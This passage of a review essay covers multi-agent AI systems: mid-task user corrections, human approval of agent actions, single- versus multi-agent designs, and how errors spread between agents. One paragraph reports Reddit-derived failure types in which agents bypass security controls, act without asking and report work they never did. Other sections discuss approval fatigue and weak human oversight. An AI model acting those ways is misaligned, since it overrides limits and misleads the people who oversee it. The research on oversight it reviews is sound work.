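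It is harder to tell what the user consented to in a nested plan. A subagent receives the orchestrator's instruction in place of a user's message, so a task the user never wanted can look authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the check when the orchestrator assigns a task, and again on the subagent's whole history before the subagent returns its result.

### Changing the request during a task

In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents can adapt to new information partway through a task. Their benchmark, InterruptBench, has 165 tasks on five kinds of website, including a shop, a map and a coding platform. A language model rewrote each task so that the first request left out a detail, got one wrong or included an unnecessary one. A later message added, revised or retracted that detail, which restored the original task and its known answer. The team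 reviewed all the messages by hand.

Each test began with a full run on the flawed request. The team then replayed the first 60% of its actions, inserted the message and let the agent continue. The table shows how often six models completed the corrected task.

| Model | Addition | Revision | Retraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 54% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 39% |
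| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38% | 37% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 30% | 26% | 30% |
| Qwen3 | 27% | 26% | 28% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 22% | 18% | 19% |

Without the message, the models completed 8% to 13% of the tasks with a missing detail, 1% to 5% of those with a wrong one and 13% to 30% of those with an unnecessary one. The messages clearly helped, but Zou and colleagues did not compare these results with runs that had the correct request from the start, so the tasks' difficulty may explain the failures as much as the interruption does. All six models date from 2025, and current ones would probably do better.

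Agents that adapted usually did so within about ten actions. In the addition tests, the message changed the average number of actions by less than one but increased the models' output by 38 to 1,699 tokens. Haiku's output increased the most, from 3,896 to 5,595 tokens, mostly in runs that failed with or without the message. Retractions shortened the work for every model. Opus, for example, averaged 12.1 actions with the message and 20.2 without it.

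The effect of timing varied by model. Opus completed 47% of tasks when the message came a fifth of the way through and 57% when it came four-fifths of the way through, while DeepSeek fell from 30% to 24%. Zou and colleagues suggest that large models can reuse their earlier work, while weaker ones keep using outdated assumptions. Sonnet doesn't fit this pattern well, since it fell from 47% to 42%.

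The team also tested requests with several flaws, which the user corrected one at a time. Opus's score rose from 5% with no corrections to 42% with three. The third correction did not improve DeepSeek's score.

In one task, the agent had to compare walking and driving times to Carnegie Mellon University, and the user then changed the starting point. In a failed run, the agent left the old starting point in the form and reported times from there. In a successful run, it entered the new one and recalculated both routes. The invoice job is harder in one respect, because it involves reversing an outside effect, which none of the messages in InterruptBench required.

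### User studies of shared plans

Mozannar and colleagues watched 12 people use Magentic-UI for an hour each. All were somewhat familiar with agents, but none had used this one. They ran three tasks at once: ordering a pizza, collecting recipes in a file, and working out whether annual passes to an aquarium would save money.

Participants often edited the plan before it ran, usually to add their own preferences. Changes during the run worked less reliably, and three people were disappointed that the agent ignored theirs. Four wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, as the accountant does with the dates. Four also wanted a third option when the system asked them to approve or reject an action.

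People did not always intervene when they noticed a problem. One participant saw that the agent was taking aquarium prices from an unofficial website but decided to trust the result.

The same team tested how much help from a user improved results on 162 general research tasks, with a language model playing the user. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had extra information, including a plan written by a person. The agent asked this user for help in only 10% of tasks. But the simulated user supplied the final answer in 18% of tasks, when the agent had no answer, so the gain does not come only from better guidance.

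In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) ran a much larger study with 248 participants. An agent planned and carried out six everyday tasks in a simulation, including booking flights and paying by credit card, and the researchers varied how much people took part in each stage. Participants corrected some faulty plans and execution errors, which improved the results. In other tasks, their changes made the plan worse. Taking part was mentally demanding and made people less confident in their decisions. It also did not help them judge when to trust the agent, perhaps because the faulty plans looked plausible.

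### Approval fatigue and missed errors

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people often can't keep up with the oversight expected of them, since they have to judge whether each of the agent's steps is accurate and safe while pursuing their own goal. Repeated approval requests lead to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. People are also more likely to agree with a decision if they see it before making their own.

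The evidence for approval fatigue is strong. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Since most requests are probably harmless, the company commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers in which one request per session showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

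The automated check blocked 89.0% of the same commands. The testers refused only six that it allowed, so asking a person as well would have raised the share caught to 89.6%. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was making the check the default. The testers were also working in a practice environment, so people may be more careful with their own projects.

People can pay attention and still miss an error. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants ran tests and inspected results while overseeing agents, but didn't produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied widely.

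The most serious agent failures may be the hardest to notice. Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts about agents, found 4,367 that described a failure, and sorted these into 23 types. They then asked 73 experienced users to rate examples. Users generally expected the more serious types to be harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61). These types included bypassing security controls, acting without asking, and reporting work that the agent had not done. The ratings are weaker evidence than a test of what people notice, because they are opinions about short descriptions and only 14 to 17 people judged each type.

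Many people do not try to follow every step. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 30.8% of software practitioners reported reviewing changes step by step, 52.3% checking the result at the end, and 40.2% letting agents run with little active monitoring (respondents could report more than one habit). Even so, 60% of respondents to a May 2026 Stack Overflow survey blocked agents from making unapproved changes, according to eWeek's *85% Reject an AI Boss*.

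One reply to the critics is that systems ask people to approve the wrong things. Anthropic found that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission requests. People may reject a plan over taste, so this doesn't show that they catch 39% of errors, but they clearly don't just approve plans automatically. A nested plan offers many decisions of similar size, such as whether to accept a converted file before importing it.

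Another reply is that experienced users change how they supervise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* found that experienced users approve all actions automatically more often than new users do, but also interrupt Claude more often. Blockchain News reports that new users interrupt about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%. Experienced users could be interrupting more because they supervise better or because they give Claude harder work.

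Software can also point people to the parts of an agent's work worth checking. In *VeriLA*, Sung, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a program on human judgements to check each subtask's result and flag likely failures, so that people inspect only those. They tried it on mathematics problems averaging fewer than six subtasks, far simpler than most agent work. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces a test of whether automated monitors can find important choices that an agent never mentioned and point users to the evidence.

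These replies support fewer and better-prepared requests. They don't rescue the practice of asking a person about every action.

### Choosing where to ask for approval

Whether to ask depends on how likely the action is to be wrong, how hard it is to reverse and what the delay costs. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong, d the chance that the person would notice, L the loss if a wrong action goes ahead, and c the cost of asking, including the delay. Asking is worthwhile if

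p × d × L > c.

If the harness can reverse the action, L is only the effort of finding and reversing it. The harness can delete a single imported record in seconds, so asking a person about it is almost never worthwhile.

For the reminders, by contrast, whether asking is worthwhile depends on how often the accountant would notice a wrong list. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the list is wrong, a wrong list would take staff 20 hours to sort out, and checking it takes ten minutes. If the accountant would notice half of such errors, asking saves an average of 30 minutes, which is more than the check takes. If the accountant would notice only 13.6%, as Anthropic's testers did, it saves about eight minutes, which is less than the check takes. Each extra request also makes people less attentive to later ones, which adds to c.

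Showing the right evidence can raise d considerably. With 36% of the dates wrong, a random sample of ten invoices would include at least one wrong date 98.9% of the time, and the accountant could spot it if the original date was next to the new one. A random sample is much less likely to include a rare error. If 1% of tax codes were wrong, a sample of ten would include one only 9.6% of the time.

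Magentic-UI asks for approval based on whether an action can be reversed. Its developers label each type of action as always, possibly or never irreversible. The system asks the user before taking always irreversible actions, such as uploading a file, and takes never irreversible ones, such as scrolling a page, without asking. For possibly irreversible actions, such as clicking a button, a language model decides whether to ask. Half of the 12 study participants thought that adding an item to a shopping cart did not need approval, while several wanted to approve payments.

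Claude Code lets agents read files and edit those inside the project without review, and sends riskier actions to the automated check. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. The check looks for destructive or unauthorised actions, so it would probably miss a wrong due date. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

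Delay does much more harm in some tasks than in others. An agent repairing a failed server may have to act before anyone can answer, while the reminders can wait overnight in an outbox. The orchestrator can meanwhile work on branches that don't depend on the answer. If nobody has replied by morning, the reminders should stay in the outbox, because sending them a day late does less harm than sending wrong ones.

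## The case for fewer subtasks and fewer agents

Most of the methods above are meant to limit errors when an orchestrator divides a job among subagents. Some companies that build agents argue that dividing the job causes many of those errors, and they would give most of the work to one agent with a single continuous context.

### How dividing a job creates errors

Yan (2025) made this argument in *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, an essay for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. In the essay's hypothetical example, agents are asked to copy Flappy Bird, a phone game in which a bird flies between green pipes. One subagent misunderstands its task and draws a background like that of Super Mario Bros. Another builds a bird that moves nothing like the original. The orchestrator then has to combine two pieces that don't fit.

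Sending each subagent the original request helps only a little. By the time the orchestrator divides the job, it has usually talked to the user and looked things up, and any detail it learned could change how a subagent should interpret its task. Yan therefore recommends passing on the full record of an agent's work. Even that doesn't prevent conflicts between subagents that run at the same time, because they can't see each other's work. Every action involves small, unwritten decisions, such as which drawing style to use, and two subagents may decide differently.

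Suppose the orchestrator runs the date and currency subagents at the same time, and both read the invoice dates in the original export. The date subagent finds the old system's settings and correctly reads the dates as day first. The currency subagent reads them as month first wherever that gives a valid date. An invoice from 3 April then has the right date in the new file but the exchange rate for 4 March. If the company has 365 foreign-currency invoices, one for each day of the year, 132 of them get the rate for the wrong day.

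The subagents report converting 3,650 dates and finding 365 exchange rates. Both reports are true, and each column would pass a check on its own. The orchestrator would need each subagent's interpretation of ambiguous dates to detect the problem. The currency subagent leaves its interpretation out of its summary because it never identified the dates as ambiguous.

A single agent is more likely to settle the date order once and keep to it. Suppose an agent that has to guess the order is right 80% of the time, and that two subagents guess independently:

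| Arrangement | Right throughout | Dates and rates conflict | Wrong throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Two subagents | 64% | 32% | 4% |

Dividing the work between two subagents lowers the chance of a correct file from 80% to 64% if nobody compares their results. With five subagents that each have to make the same guess, the chance would be 33%. But if a check compares the two results and flags conflicts, only 4% of files go through with an unnoticed error, compared with 20% for a single agent. In practice, copies of one model tend to guess alike, which makes both effects smaller.

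Subagents also discover information that other subagents need. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) gives the example of a code review in which the security subagent finds a flaw in the login system that affects the architecture subagent's analysis. The orchestrator has to recognise that the flaw matters to the architecture subagent and pass the finding on, and critical details often get lost after several such handoffs.

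Fixed roles can also leave an agent without the tools it needs. Neubig's *Don't Sleep on Single-agent Systems* discusses a coding system with separate agents for finding a fault, editing the code and verifying the result. The verifier can't search the code to confirm its answer, even when it needs to, because only the fault-finding agent has the search tools. Similarly, a checking subagent that could open only the converted invoice file couldn't look up the original dates.

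### From Cognition's essay to Anthropic's advice

Neubig wrote that essay for OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, when GPT-4o was among the leading models. It proposed combining the specialists' tools and instructions in one general agent. Yan went further in June 2025 and advised developers to rule out by default any design in which agents act without seeing each other's relevant decisions. One of Yan's examples was earlier coding tools in which a large model described an edit and a small model applied it. The small model often misread slightly ambiguous descriptions, and developers have since mostly given both jobs to one model. A write-up of a later session with Yan, jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025), compares such handoffs to a game of telephone.

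By April 2026, Cognition was using several agents in its own products. In *Multi-Agents*, Yan (2026) still advises against letting several agents write code in parallel, but recommends extra agents that search, review or give advice while one agent makes the changes. For larger jobs, one Devin agent can also manage others. Cognition found this harder than it expected. The managers gave overly detailed instructions about code they didn't know well, and acted as if their subagents had the same information they did. Subagents didn't pass on discoveries that mattered to other agents unless Cognition worked specifically on getting them to. Yan also discounts the well-known demonstrations in which large groups of agents built a web browser or a compiler, because those projects had a simple test of success that most software lacks.

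Other companies have merged agents they originally separated. Sierra, which helps businesses build agents, had separate ones for its own customer service, data analysis, engineering and sales. According to 虎嗅网's *猛蹬了几万行代码之后，我发现多角色Agent 和超长任务可能是两大坑* (2026), a Chinese commentary, staff had to choose which agent to use, and tasks that crossed departments lost their shared context. Sierra replaced the separate agents with a single one.

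Anthropic made a similar choice for the shopping agent it released in September 2026. 凤凰网's *Anthropic“开源”电商Agent* (2026) reports that the company kept a single agent because the customer's cart, budget, preferences and orders all belong to the same conversation.

In October, Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) extended this advice to business agents in general. It observes that companies often give each team its own subagent, so the system mirrors the organisation chart. It recommends moving many of these subagents' jobs into the main agent, which loads instructions and tools only when it needs them. In comparisons at several companies, this design frequently produced better results than either a team of subagents or one giant prompt, often with lower costs and shorter delays.

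Those comparisons are limited evidence because Anthropic doesn't name the customers. KIberblick's *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (2026), a German trade report on the advice, points out that Anthropic's article also promotes the company's own migration tools. The report also describes a merger that made a customer-support agent faster but introduced an error. The agent began answering a question about delivery dates itself when it should have checked with the shipping specialist, because the boundary that had forced it to look up the answer was gone.

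For this reason, Anthropic suggests merging subagents one at a time, starting with those that wait for each other's results or use the same data. After each merger, developers should rerun a set of test tasks and check which now fail, since a higher average score can hide a new failure. They should run each task more than once, because in one example the new failure appeared in only one of two runs.

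### What a team of agents costs

In Anthropic's tests, teams of agents typically used 3 to 10 times more tokens than a single agent on equivalent tasks. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* attributes this to copying context to each agent, sending messages between agents and summarising results for handoffs. In one experiment, the company divided software work between planner, implementer, tester and reviewer agents, which spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself.

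Teams of agents can also be slower than a single agent, even when their members work in parallel, because they do much more computing in total. One of Anthropic's customers found a single agent roughly twice as fast as the team of agents it had used before, according to KIberblick.

Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) tested newer models, OpenAI's GPT 6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, on a benchmark where agents build applications. Each model worked alone and as a team, at medium and at maximum reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as a single agent, depending on the model and effort level. The difference in scores was statistically significant in only one of the four comparisons, Sol at medium effort. Vals AI concludes that a team can help, but that letting one agent reason for longer is an alternative worth considering.

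A fair comparison therefore gives the single agent the same token budget as the team. In the invoice model from the first section, one attempt at a 40-step subtask succeeds 66.9% of the time. If a team uses three times as many tokens, the same budget would allow one agent three attempts. If those attempts were independent and a check could reliably recognise a good result, at least one would succeed 96.4% of the time. Retries often repeat the original mistake, so 96.4% is an upper limit, but it is still a high rate for a team to match.

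### One agent correcting its own work

Supporters of a single agent expect it to notice many of its own errors because it has the whole history in its context. Suppose it wrote the date script to read the month first and later, while looking up exchange rates, comes across 25/03/2026, which can only have the day first. Since it can see both the script and the new date, the agent can connect them, correct the script and look up the affected rates again. In a team, the currency subagent would have to report the odd date, and the orchestrator would have to realise that it matters to the date subagent.

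Early research gave little support for this hope. As Chen and colleagues summarise it, models did not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside information. Those results matter less for agents at work, which often receive such information, such as a failed test, an error message or a date that begins with 25.

Evidence from 2026 shows that models can find many of their own mistakes. Cognition has a separate agent, Devin Review, check the code that Devin writes. Devin Review finds an average of two bugs in each set of proposed changes, and about 58% of the bugs are severe. Cognition doesn't report how many bugs Devin Review misses.

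But the review works best when the reviewer starts without any of the coding agent's context. Yan explains that the reviewer then has to work backwards from the code, so it questions decisions that the coding agent accepted, including mistaken instructions from the user. The reviewer also has much less to read, which helps because models make worse decisions as their context grows (an effect called context rot). A coding agent's history may contain hours of commands and abandoned ideas.

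The coding agent then uses its fuller history, including what it knows of the user's instructions, to decide which of the reported bugs to fix. Without this step, the two agents can keep repeating the same exchanges or do work that nobody asked for. Cognition's experience suggests that a fresh context is better for finding an error, while the full history is better for deciding what to do about it. This weakens the case for having one agent do everything, though it fits Yan's newer advice to have one agent make all the changes.

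Rahman and colleagues found that an agent working alone still misses many of its own mistakes. Newer models are better at checking work, and Anthropic says that orchestrators as capable as Claude Opus 4.5 can increasingly judge a subagent's work without a separate verifier.

The history of a very long job may also be too long to fit in the context. Yan's solution in 2025 was a second model that compresses the history into its main events and decisions, and Cognition trained a small model to do this. Yan acknowledges that this is hard to get right. The compressed history can also drop a detail, just as a handoff can. If it records that the dates are finished but leaves out how the script read them, the single agent has no more information than an orchestrator would.

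### The reply from supporters of splitting

Supporters of splitting tasks reply that a single agent's long context collects irrelevant material along with the agent's own errors, which can influence later steps. Anthropic's earlier guide describes a support agent that looks up a customer's order while diagnosing a technical fault. The lookup adds more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's context, but the agent needs only 50 to 100 of them. A subagent can read the full record and return only the facts the agent needs.

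Separate contexts also let agents process more information. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) cites Anthropic's research system, in which several subagents search in parallel. The system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent on Anthropic's internal test and used 3.75 times as many tokens. Some of the gain probably came from the extra tokens, but Epoch AI argues that a single agent couldn't have used that many as effectively, because models handle very long contexts poorly.

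*Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng, 2026) tested this point on long programming jobs. In its system, CAID, a manager works out which subtasks depend on each other, gives each subagent its own copy of the code, and merges the subagents' work into the main version after they test it. CAID beat a single agent by 14.3 percentage points on writing software libraries from scratch and by 26.7 on reproducing research papers. Giving the single agent more steps didn't close the gap. It kept reopening old decisions and broke code that had been working. Neubig, who had argued for single agents, co-wrote the paper.

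These results answer the budget objection better than the figures for Anthropic's research system do. However, the models tested included Claude 4.5 Sonnet, which is much older than the models in Vals AI's test, where teams gained less. The benefit of splitting work may be shrinking as models improve, although the two tests used different tasks.

CAID also depends on problems showing up when the manager merges the work. If one subagent renames a function and another still uses the old name, the combined program fails to run. The invoice columns would merge without an error, so the harness would need a specific test, such as one that looks up each exchange rate again using the converted date.

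Another reason to keep some subagents is that they help contain errors. Anthropic's October article lists separate permissions among the strengths of subagents, and a date subagent with no access to email can't send a wrong reminder. A single agent needs every permission the job requires. It can still work through a nested task plan, with a boundary check after each subtask, and a person can pause the work by stopping just that agent. But if one branch fails, the harness can't discard that branch's context without also losing the agent's memory of the other branches.

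### Work that each side concedes

Supporters of a single agent accept subagents for searching, reading and reviewing, where the subagent returns information and changes nothing. Anthropic also recommends subagents for parallel tasks that need fresh contexts, and when a single agent performs measurably worse because it has too much in its context, picks the wrong tools or has conflicting instructions. Neubig also accepts multiple agents when one has access to confidential information or when they act for different people.

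Supporters of splitting also accept that some work should be kept together. Epoch AI expects large gains only where subtasks need little shared context, though it believes most economically important work can be divided this way. Geng found that adding agents helped less and less once they outnumbered the subtasks that could run in parallel. Anthropic's earlier guide advises against separating the planning, writing and testing of the same feature, or separating parts that constantly affect each other.

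In the invoice job, one agent should convert the dates, currencies and tax codes, because all three depend on reading the same records in the same way. One subagent could search the old system's manual for its date settings. Another, with a clean context and read-only access to both systems, could compare a sample of converted invoices with the originals. Neither subagent would edit the file, so they couldn't introduce conflicting changes.

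## Whether errors stay inside a subtask

Supporters of splitting a task among agents and supporters of using a single agent disagree partly about how often one agent's error ends up in another's work, which researchers can measure. Some studies let agents make their own mistakes, and others plant a false statement and track it. The results range from errors that reach every agent to errors that barely change the final answer. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the other agents had anything to check the error against.

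### Error amplification in teams

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including financial research, web browsing and software repair. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and gave every arrangement the same tools, prompts and computing budget. The teams worked as follows:

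- **Independent:** three agents work separately, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralised:** an orchestrator directs three subagents and reviews what they return.
- **Decentralised:** three agents debate for three rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs subagents that can also message each other.

One of the paper's main results is that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central coordinator limits this to 4.4 times. The last column of the table is calculated from the success rates.

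| Arrangement | Success rate | Error amplification | Failure rate relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 17.2 | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 7.8 | 0.98 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 4.4 | 1.01 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 5.1 | 1.03 |

Independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, not 17 times as often. According to the paper's 2026 revision, the larger figures measure the extra work caused by coordination failures, estimated from the tokens in the agents' logs. The 17.2 figure is still hard to interpret, because independent agents never communicate, the paper records no coordination failures for them, and they took only 58% more turns than a single agent.

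The revision also tests whether amplification predicts success after controlling for model ability, the number of tools and other features of the team. The coefficient is 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.047 to 0.074, so there is no clear effect in either direction. This is only weak evidence that amplification doesn't matter, because Kim and colleagues used one amplification figure per arrangement for all 260 configurations. With only five different values, the regression can't easily separate amplification from the other differences between a debate and an orchestrated team. Amplification also appeared to do more harm on tasks that a single agent already does well (a coefficient of −0.080, with an interval from −0.148 to −0.012).

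Results varied far more by type of task than the averages suggest. On financial research, where agents could study news, company filings and operations separately, a coordinator raised success from 34.9% to 63.1%. On a planning game in which each step depends on the last, a coordinator lowered success from 56.8% to 28.2%, and independent agents reached 17.0%. These models are now old. In a web browsing test with three newer models, independent agents did worse than a single agent with GPT-5.2 but slightly better with both Gemini 3.0 models.

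### How far errors can multiply

Banu (2026), in *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control*, derives a limit on amplification that helps in judging these figures. Suppose n agents each do one subtask, each gets it wrong with probability p, and a single wrong result spoils the whole job. If the errors are independent, the job fails with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np.

Dividing by p shows that the job fails at most n times as often as one agent does on one subtask. Now let a coordinator catch and remove a share d of the errors. Each agent then passes on an error with probability p(1 − d), so the job fails with probability

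1 − (1 − p(1 − d))ⁿ ≤ np(1 − d),

and the limit falls from n to n(1 − d). For three agents that are each wrong 10% of the time, the exact figures are:

| Share of errors caught | Job fails | Amplification |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.1% | 2.71 |
| 24% | 21.1% | 2.11 |
| 50% | 14.3% | 1.43 |
| 90% | 3.0% | 0.30 |

The independent teams in the main tests had three agents, so 17.2 is far above the limit of 3. Correlated errors can't explain the excess, because the chance that at least one agent fails is never more than the sum of the agents' separate chances of failing, even when their errors are correlated. If 17.2 were a ratio of failure rates, the team's agents would have to fail at least 5.7 times as often as an agent working alone, or the step that joins the answers would have to add many errors.

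Across the tests as a whole, 17.2 and 4.4 cannot be ratios of failure rates. A single agent failed 53.4% of the time, so even a team that always failed would have a ratio of only 1.87. Banu describes them as such ratios, which conflicts with the revised paper, but rightly warns against using them to estimate n or d. Doing so would imply that the coordinator caught 74% of errors (1 − 4.4/17.2), whereas Kim and colleagues measured an average reduction in factual errors of only 22.7% in teams whose agents or orchestrator checked the work.

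The limit compares a team that does n subtasks with an agent that does one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of splitting. The multiplication comes from the amount of work rather than the number of agents, because a single agent that did all n subtasks would have just as many chances to go wrong. Splitting makes things worse only if it raises p, for example because a subagent lacks context, and better only if it lowers p or raises d.

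### An infection model of false statements

The limit treats agents as separate, but in most teams they read each other's work. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model this in the way epidemiologists model a disease. Let sᵢ(t) be the chance that agent i relies on a particular false statement in round t. In the next round, that chance is

sᵢ(t + 1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏(1 − βsⱼ(t))].

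Here δ is the chance that an agent drops the statement, and β is the chance that it adopts the statement from any one agent that holds it. The product covers every agent j whose output agent i reads. The first term is the chance that agent i already relied on the statement and still does, and the second is the chance that it has just adopted the statement. If β is 0.37 and an agent reads two others that both hold the error, it adopts the error 60% of the time (1 − 0.63²).

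When few agents hold the error, it tends to grow if

β × ρ > δ,

where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly the connections feed back into each other. If three agents all read each other, ρ is 2. A one-way chain has no feedback, so its ρ is zero, yet an error can still travel all the way down it. The condition therefore detects growth through repeated exposure and can miss an error that is simply handed on. Xie and colleagues themselves treat it as a rough guide and not as a calibrated measure of risk.

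The model fitted the observed spread closely. The estimated β was 0.92 in a layered chain, 0.67 in a star (where all messages pass through a central agent), and 0.37 in a mesh (where all agents can read each other). The estimated δ was never above 0.025, so once agents had adopted the false statement, they almost never gave it up.

To see whether ordinary teamwork would correct an error, Xie and colleagues planted an outdated notice about a change of data source in the first agent's instructions. They tried this on six popular frameworks for building teams of agents. In five, every agent ended up relying on the notice, even in teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance agent. This shows that calling an agent a reviewer does not make it a boundary check. But the test was hard, because the notice was plausible and carried the authority of the system's own instructions. A real mistake might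 be less convincing or contradict something else the agents could see.

In the star-shaped teams, an error planted in the central agent reached every agent, while one planted in a worker had an infection rate of 9.7% in one framework and 15.9% in the other. In a nested task plan, the orchestrator's instructions therefore need at least as much checking as the subagents' results.

Correcting the error later also left more to clean up. Agents had done 1.0 rounds of work based on the error when the correction came at the second message, and 3.9 rounds when it came at the sixth. This is nearly true by definition, since the measure counts the faulty work done before the correction. It doesn't show whether agents resist a late correction more than an early one.

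### Predicting the spread from single agents

In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted errors in six kinds of workflow, including chains, votes, debates and hierarchies. They tested three of Alibaba's Qwen models on questions whose answers combine facts from several Wikipedia pages. In one set of tests, every agent that read the shared material got the false version, while in the other only one agent did.

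Accuracy fell by an average of 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the model, when all the agents got the false version, and by about 2 to 4 points when only one did. The second result is the better measure of containment, because an error that every agent receives at the start can't spread from one to another. It suggests that teams can prevent most of the harm from one misinformed agent, at least when the others still have correct material.

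That condition may explain why these results differ so much from those of Xie and colleagues, whose agents had little reason to doubt the planted notice. The two studies also measured different outcomes, and an agent can repeat a false statement without getting the final answer wrong.

Yu and colleagues also tried to predict how far an error would spread by measuring each agent separately. Their model, called REPA, compares a normal run with one that contains an error and scores how much each agent's input and output change. It then estimates two relationships for each agent:

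- how changes in earlier agents' outputs affect this agent's input
- how a change in this agent's input affects its output

The predicted change in the final output is found by multiplying these effects along each path through the workflow, then adding up the paths. In a simplified example with one type of error, suppose a change of 0.5 in the date subagent's output changes the currency subagent's input by 0.8 times as much, and the currency subagent passes on half of that. The currency subagent's output then changes by 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.2. The full model does this calculation for four types of error at once, including false facts and departures from the source material.

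REPA was much better at ranking conditions by how strongly they spread errors than a method that related the original error directly to the final output. Its rank correlation with the measured results was 0.83 to 0.85, compared with 0.36 to 0.58 for the other method. It was only slightly better at predicting the size of the change, with an average prediction error of 0.22 to 0.24, compared with 0.25 to 0.26. REPA could therefore help a developer decide which agent most needs a check, but not how much harm an error would do.

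Yu and colleagues tested that use by disabling one agent's function and letting each method repair a single agent. Repairs guided by REPA raised accuracy from 17% to 31%, close to the undamaged team's 32%. They also built ErrPropBench-10, a benchmark of 1,500 questions in ten subject areas and question sets. The rank correlation on this benchmark ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so the predictions are less dependable on some subjects than others.

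The main weakness is that language models scored the changes. The chosen scorer agreed well with two stronger models on factual errors (0.87 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), but less well on invented content (0.60). The tasks were also all questions with written answers, and none involved a shared database or an email that someone had already sent.

### Chains that remove errors and facts

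Passing work along a chain can also remove errors. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) studied chains of two to seven agents that rewrote answers on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all earlier answers. The main tests had 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three. A scoring system split each answer into single claims and estimated how unsupported each claim was, from 0 (fully supported) to 1.

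| Chain | First agent's score | Last agent's score | Accuracy, first agent | Accuracy, last agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents | 0.413 | 0.345 | 79.5% | 79.0% |
| Three agents | 0.422 | 0.272 | 78.9% | 76.9% |

From one agent to the next, 54.6% of the tracked claims were corrected or became less wrong, 7.3% became worse, and 15.2% either disappeared or were true claims that the next agent damaged. These losses may explain why accuracy fell slightly even though unsupported content became rarer, since some of the improvement came from agents saying less.

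The results don't show that handing work on reduced the errors. Each model's average exactly matches the average for one position, so GPT-5.3 always went first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Meta's LLaMA-3-70B third. LLaMA's answers may have scored best because LLaMA makes fewer unsupported claims, or because it could read two earlier answers. Running the same models in a different order would separate the two explanations. A simpler comparison in the paper gives some evidence that revision itself helps. A single agent's score fell from 0.418 to 0.371 when it revised its own answer.

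A lower average can also hide a serious error. The date subagent could remove ten doubtful remarks from its report and still pass on the wrong date order. The average over claims would improve, but the one claim the currency subagent needs would still be false.

### Structures that slow errors and structures that spread them

| Structure | What slows errors | What spreads them |
|---|---|---|
| Separate agents | No agent reads another's work | Nothing removes an error before the results are joined |
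| Chain | An error moves one step at a time, so a check can stop it | Each agent may rely entirely on the one before |
| Star | A worker's error must pass through the centre | The centre's error reaches every worker |
| Mesh or debate | Agents can challenge each other | An agent may hear the same error from several others |
| Orchestrator with side messages | The orchestrator can still review results | Side messages add routes that it may not see |

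The evidence is clearest for stars, where moving the same error from the centre to a worker cut its spread by a factor of six to ten. It is least clear for meshes. In Xie and colleagues' fitted curves, errors built up more slowly in a mesh than in a star, but in the two mesh frameworks they tested, the error had spread almost everywhere by the third step. Yu and colleagues saw one mesh fall from 38% accuracy to 8% when all its agents received false material, while a workflow with feedback fell only from 34% to 28%. But in Kim and colleagues' tests, debating agents made fewer contradictory statements than a single agent and left out less of what they had already learned.

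Adding side messages to an orchestrated team did not help in those tests. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, rose from 1.8% with an orchestrator alone to 12.4%. Errors that build up in calculations rose from 18.3% to 26.4%, above the single agent's range of 20.9% to 24.1%. For the invoice job, this favours passing the date subagent's result through one checked handoff over letting all the subagents discuss dates with each other.

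Agents can also avoid spreading errors by barely working together. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), teams of up to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a text-based game. Agents using the older Claude models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often edited the same files and then abandoned changes that conflicted. Those using Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their changes, but mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only those using Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of their work. All the games were poor, so successful merging is evidence that the agents avoided conflicts, but not that the parts worked well together.

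### Supervisors that catch errors and supervisors that share them

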